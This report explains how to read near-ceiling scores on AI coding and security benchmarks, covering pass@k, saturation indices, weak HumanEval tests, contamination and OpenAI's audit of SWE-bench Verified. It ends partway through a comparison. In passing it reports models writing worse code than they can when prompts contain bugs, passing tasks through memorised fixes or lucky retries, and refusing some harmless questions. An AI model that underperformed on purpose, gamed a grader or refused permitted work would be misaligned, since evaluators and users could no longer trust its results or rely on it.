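# Interpreting near-ceiling scores on AI coding and cybersecurity benchmarks

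## What a benchmark score is and what happens to it near the maximum

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare models. Coding benchmarks test whether a model can write or repair programs, and cybersecurity benchmarks test whether it can break into prepared systems or find the weaknesses that would let someone do so. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the model succeeded. Developers publish scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and safety teams consult them when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

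All of this assumes that the score rises with ability, and near the maximum it hardly can. If a model scores 98%, its successor can gain at most two points, however much better it is, and some of those two points may depend on tasks with faulty answer keys. Psychologists and statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect. Several well-known coding and security benchmarks now show it, so it matters how the percentage was produced.

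### From tasks to a percentage

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one of the simplest coding benchmarks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 Python problems by hand. In each problem, the model sees the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, such as add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and writes the rest. A grader is the program, test suite or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. HumanEval's grader is a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, each of which runs the function on one chosen input and checks the output. A program that passes all its tests scores 1, any other program scores 0, and the benchmark score is the average. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to a comparison with a reference solution because two programs can look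 very different and do the same thing.

Security benchmarks can use an even simpler grader. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a secret string, the flag, and having that string proves success. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, describes a set-up for Cybench, which collects challenges from four security competitions. The model gets a command line, Python and a tool for submitting up to three answers per challenge. The grader checks whether the submitted text contains the flag, ignoring case. The evaluators ran all 39 challenges three times and averaged the results.

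The harness is the software that supplies those tools, runs the model's actions and limits its time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Its settings affect the score. Success rises with more samples, more turns and longer reasoning. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a specialised security model, therefore notes that a Cybench number without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Elicitation is the work of choosing prompts, tools and budgets that bring out a model's best performance. Results in the same column of a table can come from laboratories that put very different amounts of effort into elicitation.

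### One attempt or many

The number of attempts matters most. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted how many were correct (c), and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. They then averaged the results over the problems to get the score.

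Codex-12B, the largest model in the paper, reached 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. Only the number of attempts and the randomness setting suited to each differed between those scores. Two of the paper's example problems show why the score rises. On one, a single sample succeeds with probability 0.17, and ten independent samples raise that to about 84%. On the other, the probability is 0.005, and a hundred samples raise it to about 39%. Pass@100 therefore gives substantial credit for problems that the model almost always gets wrong on a single attempt.

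Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the one good program. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose the best of 100 samples, but only 44.5% when they took the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Pass@k therefore overstates how useful a coding assistant is to a programmer without a test suite, but it should be taken seriously in security when an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked.

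A benchmark can also count a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that work through a task in steps, with tools) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 544 easy questions about text and images, on which the best models score near the maximum. The table compares some of these results.

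| Model, benchmark and k | At least one of k succeeds | Single attempt | All k succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B, HumanEval, k = 10 | 46.8% | 28.8% | not reported |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified, k = 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified, k = 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Humanity's First Exam, k = 4 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

In these examples, the gap between the columns narrows as the scores rise. GPT-6.2 Astra fails nearly the same questions every time, so extra attempts barely change its score. The same thing happens in code. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), which compared 15 models on programs for quantum computers, found that giving GPT-6 Astra five attempts instead of one did not raise its score on three of four suites.

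A stricter scoring rule separates the leading models again. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four closely related versions and counted a success only if the model answered every version correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in total. The five best models, which scored 96 to 98% on single attempts, averaged 85.8% under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule, partly because it refused some harmless questions. These were not coding tasks, so the drop on coding benchmarks may be a different size, but small error rates still compound when every attempt has to succeed.

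### Ceilings in tests of people

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone tested a language model. *Robustness of statistical methods*, a study of ceiling and floor effects, uses dictionary definitions to identify two features of a ceiling effect. Scores bunch near the maximum, so the measure stops responding to changes in the underlying trait. The bunching also alters other properties of the scores, such as their variance, which can interfere with statistical methods. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* created a ceiling deliberately by recoding every simulated test score above 33 as 33. The mean came out too low, the median was less affected, and the estimate of how much people differ was affected most.

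Even a small share of perfect scores can make a test look less related to later outcomes than it is. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* followed school students who had taken an ability test in ninth grade, in a version meant for high-ability students of that age. Less than about 5% of the sample got a perfect score on any one test, but that was enough to make the correlation between ability and later achievement look weaker than it was. A poor correlation between a saturated coding benchmark and usefulness at work is therefore not yet evidence that the two are only weakly related, because the models may differ in ways the benchmark can no longer measure.

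### Saturation and stagnation

AI benchmarks with scores near the maximum are usually called saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. It also turns these two conditions into a numerical index. When only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. Five models tied at 30% would be an example. They have plenty of room to improve, and a new training method may spread them out again. The tie may also come from noise or a defect in the benchmark. If the five models were tied at 97% instead, the benchmark would show little of any improvement in the next generation, because there is almost no room left above them.

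Whether models reach human level doesn't matter under this definition, since they can match people and still differ measurably from one another. Models can also saturate a test and still have room to improve at the skill it measures. In the quantum programming comparison, the highest pass@1 was 98.7% on the standard problems and 63.8% on the hard ones, and all 15 models scored lower on the hard ones.

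### HumanEval, and the programs it should have failed

Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the best score rose from Codex's 28.8% in 2021 to about 90% in 2024. There was reason to doubt the scores long before they reached that level.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that a handful of tests per problem would miss wrong programs. They had ChatGPT write about 30 seed inputs for each problem, altered those automatically to get about 1,000 more, and checked each program's output against a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (Their starting average is higher than the original 7.7 and includes four problems with over a hundred checks each.) GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%,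 and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%.

One of the wrong programs shows how this happens. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then, in its last line, converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order on the original test inputs, but came out in the wrong order on two lists containing 6, 8 and 1.

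The extra tests also changed the ranking. Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original benchmark but beat it on the expanded one. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in the reference solutions to 18 problems, or 11% of the total. One solution rejected the valid date 31 December 1999 because the code was missing a pair of brackets.

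### Four ways to reach the top

A cluster of scores near the maximum can have four causes, and they often occur together.

The welcome explanation for a near-maximum score is that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues remark that if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means that people can consider the task solved. That conclusion depends on the benchmark's validity.

Faulty tasks and graders are the second cause, and they can raise or lower scores. Tests that are too weak, like HumanEval's, accept incorrect solutions and so inflate scores. Tests that reject correct answers, or task descriptions too vague to show what the tests require, keep even a fully capable model below 100%. The highest score such a model could fairly earn is the benchmark's effective ceiling. Ghosh gives the example of a benchmark with about 6% of its answer keys wrong, where 95% may already be as good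 as perfect. A score well above the effective ceiling is cause for concern because some of the model's answers must match the errors.

The third cause is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may agree with a benchmark's errors because it saw them in training. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid contamination. Codex had trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from a single programming contest site. They then published HumanEval on GitHub, where later models could train on it. The effect of contamination on scores varies considerably. Ghosh cites a test in which researchers wrote new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Scores dropped by up to 8 points for the worst-affected model families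 and hardly at all for the leading models.

The fourth cause is that pass-or-fail grading has no mark above "pass", so a clumsy solution and an excellent one get the same score. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how coding agents reached their passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% of the passes as lucky, for instance because the agent retried blindly or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models, a difference the pass rate does not show.

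The records of the runs still contain some of the lost information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took tasks that the best models from one half-year had all solved, gave an AI judge only the transcripts of correct solutions, and used its comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks. In tests covering coding, cybersecurity, science and mathematics, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The method is not dependable yet, since judges from late 2024 underestimated models from early 2025 that reason at length before they answer.

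### What readers infer from a high score

People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a score of, say, 97% on a coding benchmark, and each needs different support. They may conclude that the model can do the benchmark's tasks, that it can do this kind of work in general, or that it is safe or dangerous.

A score supports a conclusion about the tasks themselves if the grader was sound, the model had not seen the answers, and the number of attempts is known. Extending that conclusion to the work in general depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. HumanEval's problems resemble simple interview questions for programmers. An employer who asks such questions assumes that someone who can write a short function can also write a longer one, which is mostly a fair assumption about people.

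Chen and colleagues tested Codex on problems made by chaining simple operations on a piece of text, such as "convert to lowercase" or "remove every third character". Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two operations can chain ten. Current models are far stronger than Codex, but the same difficulty applies to them. A test built for people relies on the fact that people who have one skill usually have certain others, and somebody has to check whether this is also true of a model.

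A high score on a capability benchmark does not show that a model is safe, and better tasks of the same kind would not change this, because such a test records what a model can do when asked, while safety also depends on what it does. The HumanEval paper gave a small example. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was able to write, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues distinguished this from a lack of skill: the model was "capable" of the task but "chooses" (their scare quotes) not to do it. In cybersecurity, a high score may even indicate greater danger, since attackers can use the same skill that finds weaknesses for repair.

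### How much a perfect score proves

Even the most modest of these conclusions is subject to statistical uncertainty, which the usual error bar understates near the maximum. The standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero at s = 100%, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also understates uncertainty on small benchmarks when scores are well below 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend other standard intervals that do not shrink to zero width at scores of 0% or 100%.

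Suppose a model with true failure rate q passes all n tasks in a benchmark. If the tasks are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n for large n. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

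| Tasks, all solved | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 39 (the Cybench set above) | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 1.8% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that solves 100 tasks out of 100 may still fail on 3 in every 100. At that rate, it would complete a job of 20 such steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, far more tasks than most coding or security benchmarks contain.

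The limit is also optimistic. It counts only the failures that the grader catches. It treats the tasks as independent, but results on challenges from the same competition or bugs from the same project tend to be correlated, and running the same 100 tasks five times does not give 500 independent results. Most importantly, it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. HumanEval's problems are short, self-contained functions written by one group of researchers, so a perfect score would limit the failure rate only on similar problems, not in a programmer's ordinary work.

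## Sixty benchmarks compared: how common saturation is and which design choices go with it

Benchmark makers decide how many tasks to include, who writes them, what form the answers take and whether the test set stays secret. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to learn whether any of these choices delays saturation. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

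The researchers began with 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and good leaderboard data. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, and others from further searches to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual tests. The final list includes HumanEval, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It has no cybersecurity benchmark, so applying the results to security tests is extrapolation.

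Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, languages and known faults, and a second reviewer checked every entry. The model scores came from public leaderboards. A benchmark often has several leaderboards with different set-ups, and many omit recent models, so the team had to judge which to trust.

### The saturation index

The study measures crowding by comparing the gap between the first and fifth model with the uncertainty in that gap. With the two scores s₁ and s₅ written as fractions,

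R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m] and S = exp(−R²),

where m is the effective number of tasks. The denominator is the standard error of the gap. A tie gives R = 0 and S = 1, and S falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from S = 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, and very high from S = 0.9, which corresponds to about 0.3.

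The researchers set m to √n, where n is the number of tasks, rather than to the more obvious n, because they did not want the size of a test to dominate the index. A benchmark with 500 tasks therefore counts as if it had about 22.

The choice of m greatly affects S. Suppose the top model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth-ranked model scores 76%. The two variance terms are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182, which add up to 0.342. With m = √500, the standard error is 0.124, so R = 0.32 and S is about 0.90, on the border of very high saturation. With m = 500, the standard error is 0.026, so R = 1.53 and S is about 0.10, which counts as low saturation.

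Replacing √n with n multiplies R² by √n, which raises S to the power √n. Raising numbers between 0 and 1 to the same power makes them all smaller but keeps their order. Benchmarks of equal size therefore keep their ranking, and benchmarks of different sizes change places only if their values were already fairly close. The category boundaries don't move, so most benchmarks drop into a lower category. The paper's five worked examples use √n, and the last column of the table shows the same calculation with n.

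| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed questions, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77, high | below 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55, moderate | below 0.001, very low |
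| Humanity's Last Exam (hard expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22, low | below 0.001, very low |

The order is the same in both columns, and all five benchmarks change category.

The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for judging how saturated any one of them is, because its categories are unreliable even with the full n. Suppose five models all had a true success rate of 78%, and each answered its own random set of 500 questions. Chance alone would put about 4 points between the best and the worst of them on average. The worked example has the same gap, yet it is labeled low saturation when the index uses the full n. The labels also fit poorly with the paper's own significance test, which treats top models as alike when R is below 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam is labeled "low" even though its R of 1.23 means that its top models count as alike on that test.

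In practice, models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together and chance has less effect on the differences between models. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training a new model, uses this fact to choose benchmarks. It resamples the questions, compares each pair of models on the same resample, and calculates the share of pairs whose difference remains distinguishable from zero. This measures separation better than the index does, but it requires every model's result on every question, while the index needs only two scores and the number of questions.

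The formula does not test the second condition in the definition of saturation, that scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. The study takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench gets an S of 0.99 with a top score of only about 79%, and the paper describes that case as stagnation. The standard error also shrinks near 100%, so a gap of a given size lowers S by more. For this reason, MATH-500 comes out as less saturated than LiveBench, even though its top five models all scored above 98%.

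### How many benchmarks are saturated

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The index ignores how high the scores are, so these 29 are benchmarks on which the top models score close together. The example leaderboards rank models from 2025, such as o3 and GPT-5, so the count applies to that generation.

Other definitions give very different counts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded a benchmark if the normalised gap between the top and median models was below 0.05, which removed only four and left 56. The top five models can be tied while the median model is far behind, so a test that no longer helps a developer choose between leading models may still help a researcher compare the whole field. In robotics, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) called a benchmark saturated once the best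 system's expected success rate was at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. All but one of its benchmarks met that condition, and those that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to do so.

### Age and size

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant. High saturation was already common among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, at 42.9%, compared with 54.5% among those older than 60 months. The mean S was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one.

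The researchers attribute the trend to exposure, because developers optimise against the same benchmark year after year and its questions, or close variants, end up in training data. After controlling for age, they found no significant association between saturation and either measure of popularity, citations or the number of developer reports that used a benchmark. But older benchmarks were also written for weaker models, and the data cannot separate that explanation from exposure.

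Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, and size and age were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Part of the association with size comes from how the index is calculated. If the worked example had 2,000 tasks instead of 500 and the same scores, R² would double and S would drop from 0.90 to 0.81. That drop is still meaningful, because a larger test set measures the same gap more precisely.

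Adding tasks to a benchmark helps only if models differ on them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on a 406-question test of Indian financial regulation taken by twelve models. A question that k of the models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) pairs of models. A question that six get right separates 36 pairs, one that eleven get right separates 11, and one that all twelve get right separates none. About a third of the questions (134) accounted for 68.9% of the separated pairs, summed over all questions. On a test where the best models score 97%, nearly all the questions are ones that those models all get right, and adding more like them would not help separate those models.

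### Secrecy, format and expert authors

Several common precautions showed no measurable benefit. The best known is keeping the test set private, which has "no protective effect" according to the study's abstract. That claim is too strong for the evidence, because only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half the benchmarks in each group were saturated, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 37 percentage points, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Keeping a test private also makes its high scores easier to believe, even if it saturates as quickly as a public one, because the models are less likely to have seen the answers.

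The comparison of answer formats has a firmer basis, with 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers and 28 of similar age that offer fixed choices. Saturation did not differ noticeably between the two groups, though the margin of error is still around 25 points. The comparison of 14 benchmarks that use templates, meaning questions that fill in a fixed pattern, with 46 that don't gave a p-value of 0.10. This misses the usual threshold for significance, but it doesn't show that templates make no difference.

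English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones. They were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age explains the difference. That may be right, though saturation rises only weakly with age in the same data. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the 20 without. Age complicates this comparison too, because the 40 were about 20 months older and people have had longer to find their mistakes.

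Expert authorship is the only design choice that appeared to reduce saturation. At comparable ages, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and the study names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, two sets of reasoning problems, as expert-designed tests that had lasted. MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are counterexamples. The study classes both as expert-written, but MATH-500 has an S of 0.92, and the scores listed for GPQA Diamond give an S of about 0.80.

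GPQA's history suggests that expert question writers can delay saturation. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, argued in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA, released at the end of 2023, was not really saturated until the winter of 2025. By contrast, some mathematics tests were saturated as soon as the first models trained to reason at length arrived. GPQA's makers paid several experts to review each question and had specialists in other fields attempt the questions to check that they found them hard. This process makes questions both harder and more reliable, so it is difficult to say how much of the benefit comes from the question writers' expertise.

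All these comparisons are observational. Benchmark makers who kept tests private or hired experts may also have differed from others in budget, care and ambition. The joint analysis, a Bayesian regression, accounted for 88% of the variation in S, but a model with this many properties can fit 60 benchmarks closely and still predict new ones badly. A stronger test of whether secrecy delays saturation would be to randomly split a new benchmark's questions into public and private halves and track both for several years. The study also did not examine how benchmarks calculate their scores, as *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) points out, so its results cannot show whether graded scores would stay useful longer than pass-or-fail ones.

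### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues regard the saturation of a valid test as good news. Saturation is a problem when scores crowd together because the test is too small or shallow to detect differences that still exist. In their conference slides, they call saturated benchmarks with known validity problems the worst case, because people may believe that a question about the models' abilities has been settled. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, since regulators often cannot update them as fast as the tests become outdated.

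Burnham goes further and says that a saturated benchmark is "not a problem", even if models max it out on the day of release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a clean saturated test can also still be used to compare cheaper models and to catch faults in a product when it fails a task that every recent system solves.

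The study recommends publishing uncertainty and a measure of crowding alongside the best score, reporting results by sub-skill, using larger test sets, and setting conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark once the index stays high. Any rule that sets a cut-off for retirement also has to specify the index formula, because MATH-500 would qualify for retirement with √n but not with n. Preferably, the rule would also check how close the scores are to the ceiling.

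Few such rules exist. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, notes that software libraries have version numbers and warnings before a feature is removed, and that benchmarks have nothing comparable. Model developers mostly stop reporting a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no results for MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, although Indian models show their best results on these tests. The paper cautions that developers may also omit a score for reasons unrelated to saturation, such as cost or strategy. OpenAI was unusually explicit when it dropped a coding benchmark, and explained its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

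Two proposals would make retirement more orderly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a documentation template in which benchmark makers state in advance how they will update or retire a test and what would trigger a review, such as saturation or contamination. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead gradually phases benchmarks out of a combined score. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers, which measure how well it separates models, how many models have taken it and how recent those models are. As the leading models' scores converge, the first number approaches zero, and so does the weight. This avoids an arbitrary retirement date, but a combined score whose components keep changing is harder to compare from year to year.

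### Refreshing the questions

The study also recommends adding new questions regularly, but its own examples give only mixed support. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, and both had high saturation. New questions protect against memorised answers, but they do not separate models that have become equally good at that kind of question unless the makers also raise the difficulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* notes that continuous updating also costs much more than a fixed test.

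Making a benchmark harder prevents saturation only briefly when models improve quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would answer them correctly between about 47% and 75% of the time. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The benchmark still ranked mid-scoring models well. The paper also provides the difficulty of every question, so others can select a harder subset without writing a new benchmark.

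Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare, because a lower score may mean a worse model or a harder set. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends running an unchanged set every time and reporting the new questions separately. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* links two versions through anchor tasks that appear in both, as makers of school exams do. Some models must still fail the anchor tasks, since a task that every model solves can't be used to compare the two versions.

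### Replacing the classic format

A different response is to write a different kind of test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic benchmarks as text-only tasks that take an expert a few hours, are easy to grade, and are within reach of human experts but not of models. It argues that this design no longer works and that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these four features.

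Using visual tasks instead of text is the easiest option. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the assembly manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. People seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Visual tests may not stay hard for long, though, because models are improving rapidly in this area, according to the same article.

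Another option is to use tasks whose answers are hard to grade and have them graded by people who already judge such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Law reviews and writing competitions could judge AI submissions in the same way. Experts are slower and less consistent than a grading program, but they can recognise differences in quality that a pass mark hides.

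Benchmarks can also go beyond what experts can do. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. Optimisation tasks, such as making numerical software run faster, have no natural maximum, so scores can keep rising after a model passes the human baseline.

The remaining option is longer tasks. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input. Difficulty grows with the size of the program, from a few lines to, in principle, millions. Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer on the project, expected it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before release. One of these was to recreate a program of about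 16,000 lines of C, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. At the time of the podcast, models had not finished the hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, after using up to roughly a billion tokens.

Runs of that length take a lot of time as well as money. The Information reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, warned at a 2026 ICML panel that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. Benchmarks with long tasks also tend to have fewer of them, which makes every score less certain. Scores on such a benchmark can be well below the ceiling and still be too uncertain to distinguish two good models.

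Burnham suggests building a benchmark in stages to reduce the risk that it will be obsolete before it is finished. Its makers would first test current models on a few of the hardest planned tasks and move on to another project if the models solved them. Adamczewski adds that AI already speeds up his own benchmark work, he guesses by a factor of about two, and that the value of knowing what models can do may rise along with the cost of finding out.

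## SWE-bench Verified: rejected correct answers and remembered solutions

Akhtar and colleagues treated the best score so far as each benchmark's ceiling. For SWE-bench Verified, an independent estimate puts the ceiling at about 84%, based on OpenAI having engineers re-examine the tasks that one of its models kept failing. Several models now score above 90%.

### From a bug report to a graded task

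Each task starts from a GitHub issue, a public bug report or change request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that contains both the fix and new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the edit resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the edit broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

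Reusing the developers' tests saves the benchmark's makers from writing their own, but the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not to grade other people's. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the issue reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its `copy` option. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. The issue didn't mention a warning, so a model could hardly pass without having seen the fix.

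OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the original 2,294 tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, on scales from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the full process removed 68.3%. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

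GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the jump is because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### What the 2026 audit found

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the article in which it dropped the benchmark.

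The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. OpenAI calls these narrow tests and gives the example of pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. If a model produces correct diagrams without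 a function of that name, the test file still stops with an error at the import line, before checking any diagrams.

Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One example is sympy-18199, from a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers fixed this and two other issues in a single pull request, which also made the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark task includes only this issue's text but the tests for all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

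The 2024 reviewers looked for these same two kinds of flaw and rejected two-thirds of the tasks they saw. But they were not necessarily experts in the projects, and they had few strong attempted solutions to compare with the tests. The audit began with tasks that a capable model kept failing, which is a good way to find unfair ones.

### Estimating the effective ceiling

The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no one could fairly pass those 82 and the other 418 are sound, the highest fair score is 418/500, or 83.6%.

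Neither assumption is quite right. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, which leaves room for some fair passes, and o3 may have passed a few of them in some of its 64 runs. Every flawed task that a capable model could fairly solve raises the ceiling by 0.2 points. On the other side, the audit did not look at the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If o3 got through some of those because it had seen the fix in training, their tests may be just as unfair, and the ceiling for a model without such memories is lower. (The estimate also leaves out tests that accept wrong patches, which push scores up.)

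Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected partners in April 2026, scored 93.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms this score, which is an average of five trials at maximum reasoning effort. The model therefore passed an average of 469.5 tasks per trial. Only 418 tasks are sound, so at least 51.5 of those passes, on average, were on flawed tasks. The table gives the same calculation for other Claude models, using scores from the Mythos Preview card and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026.

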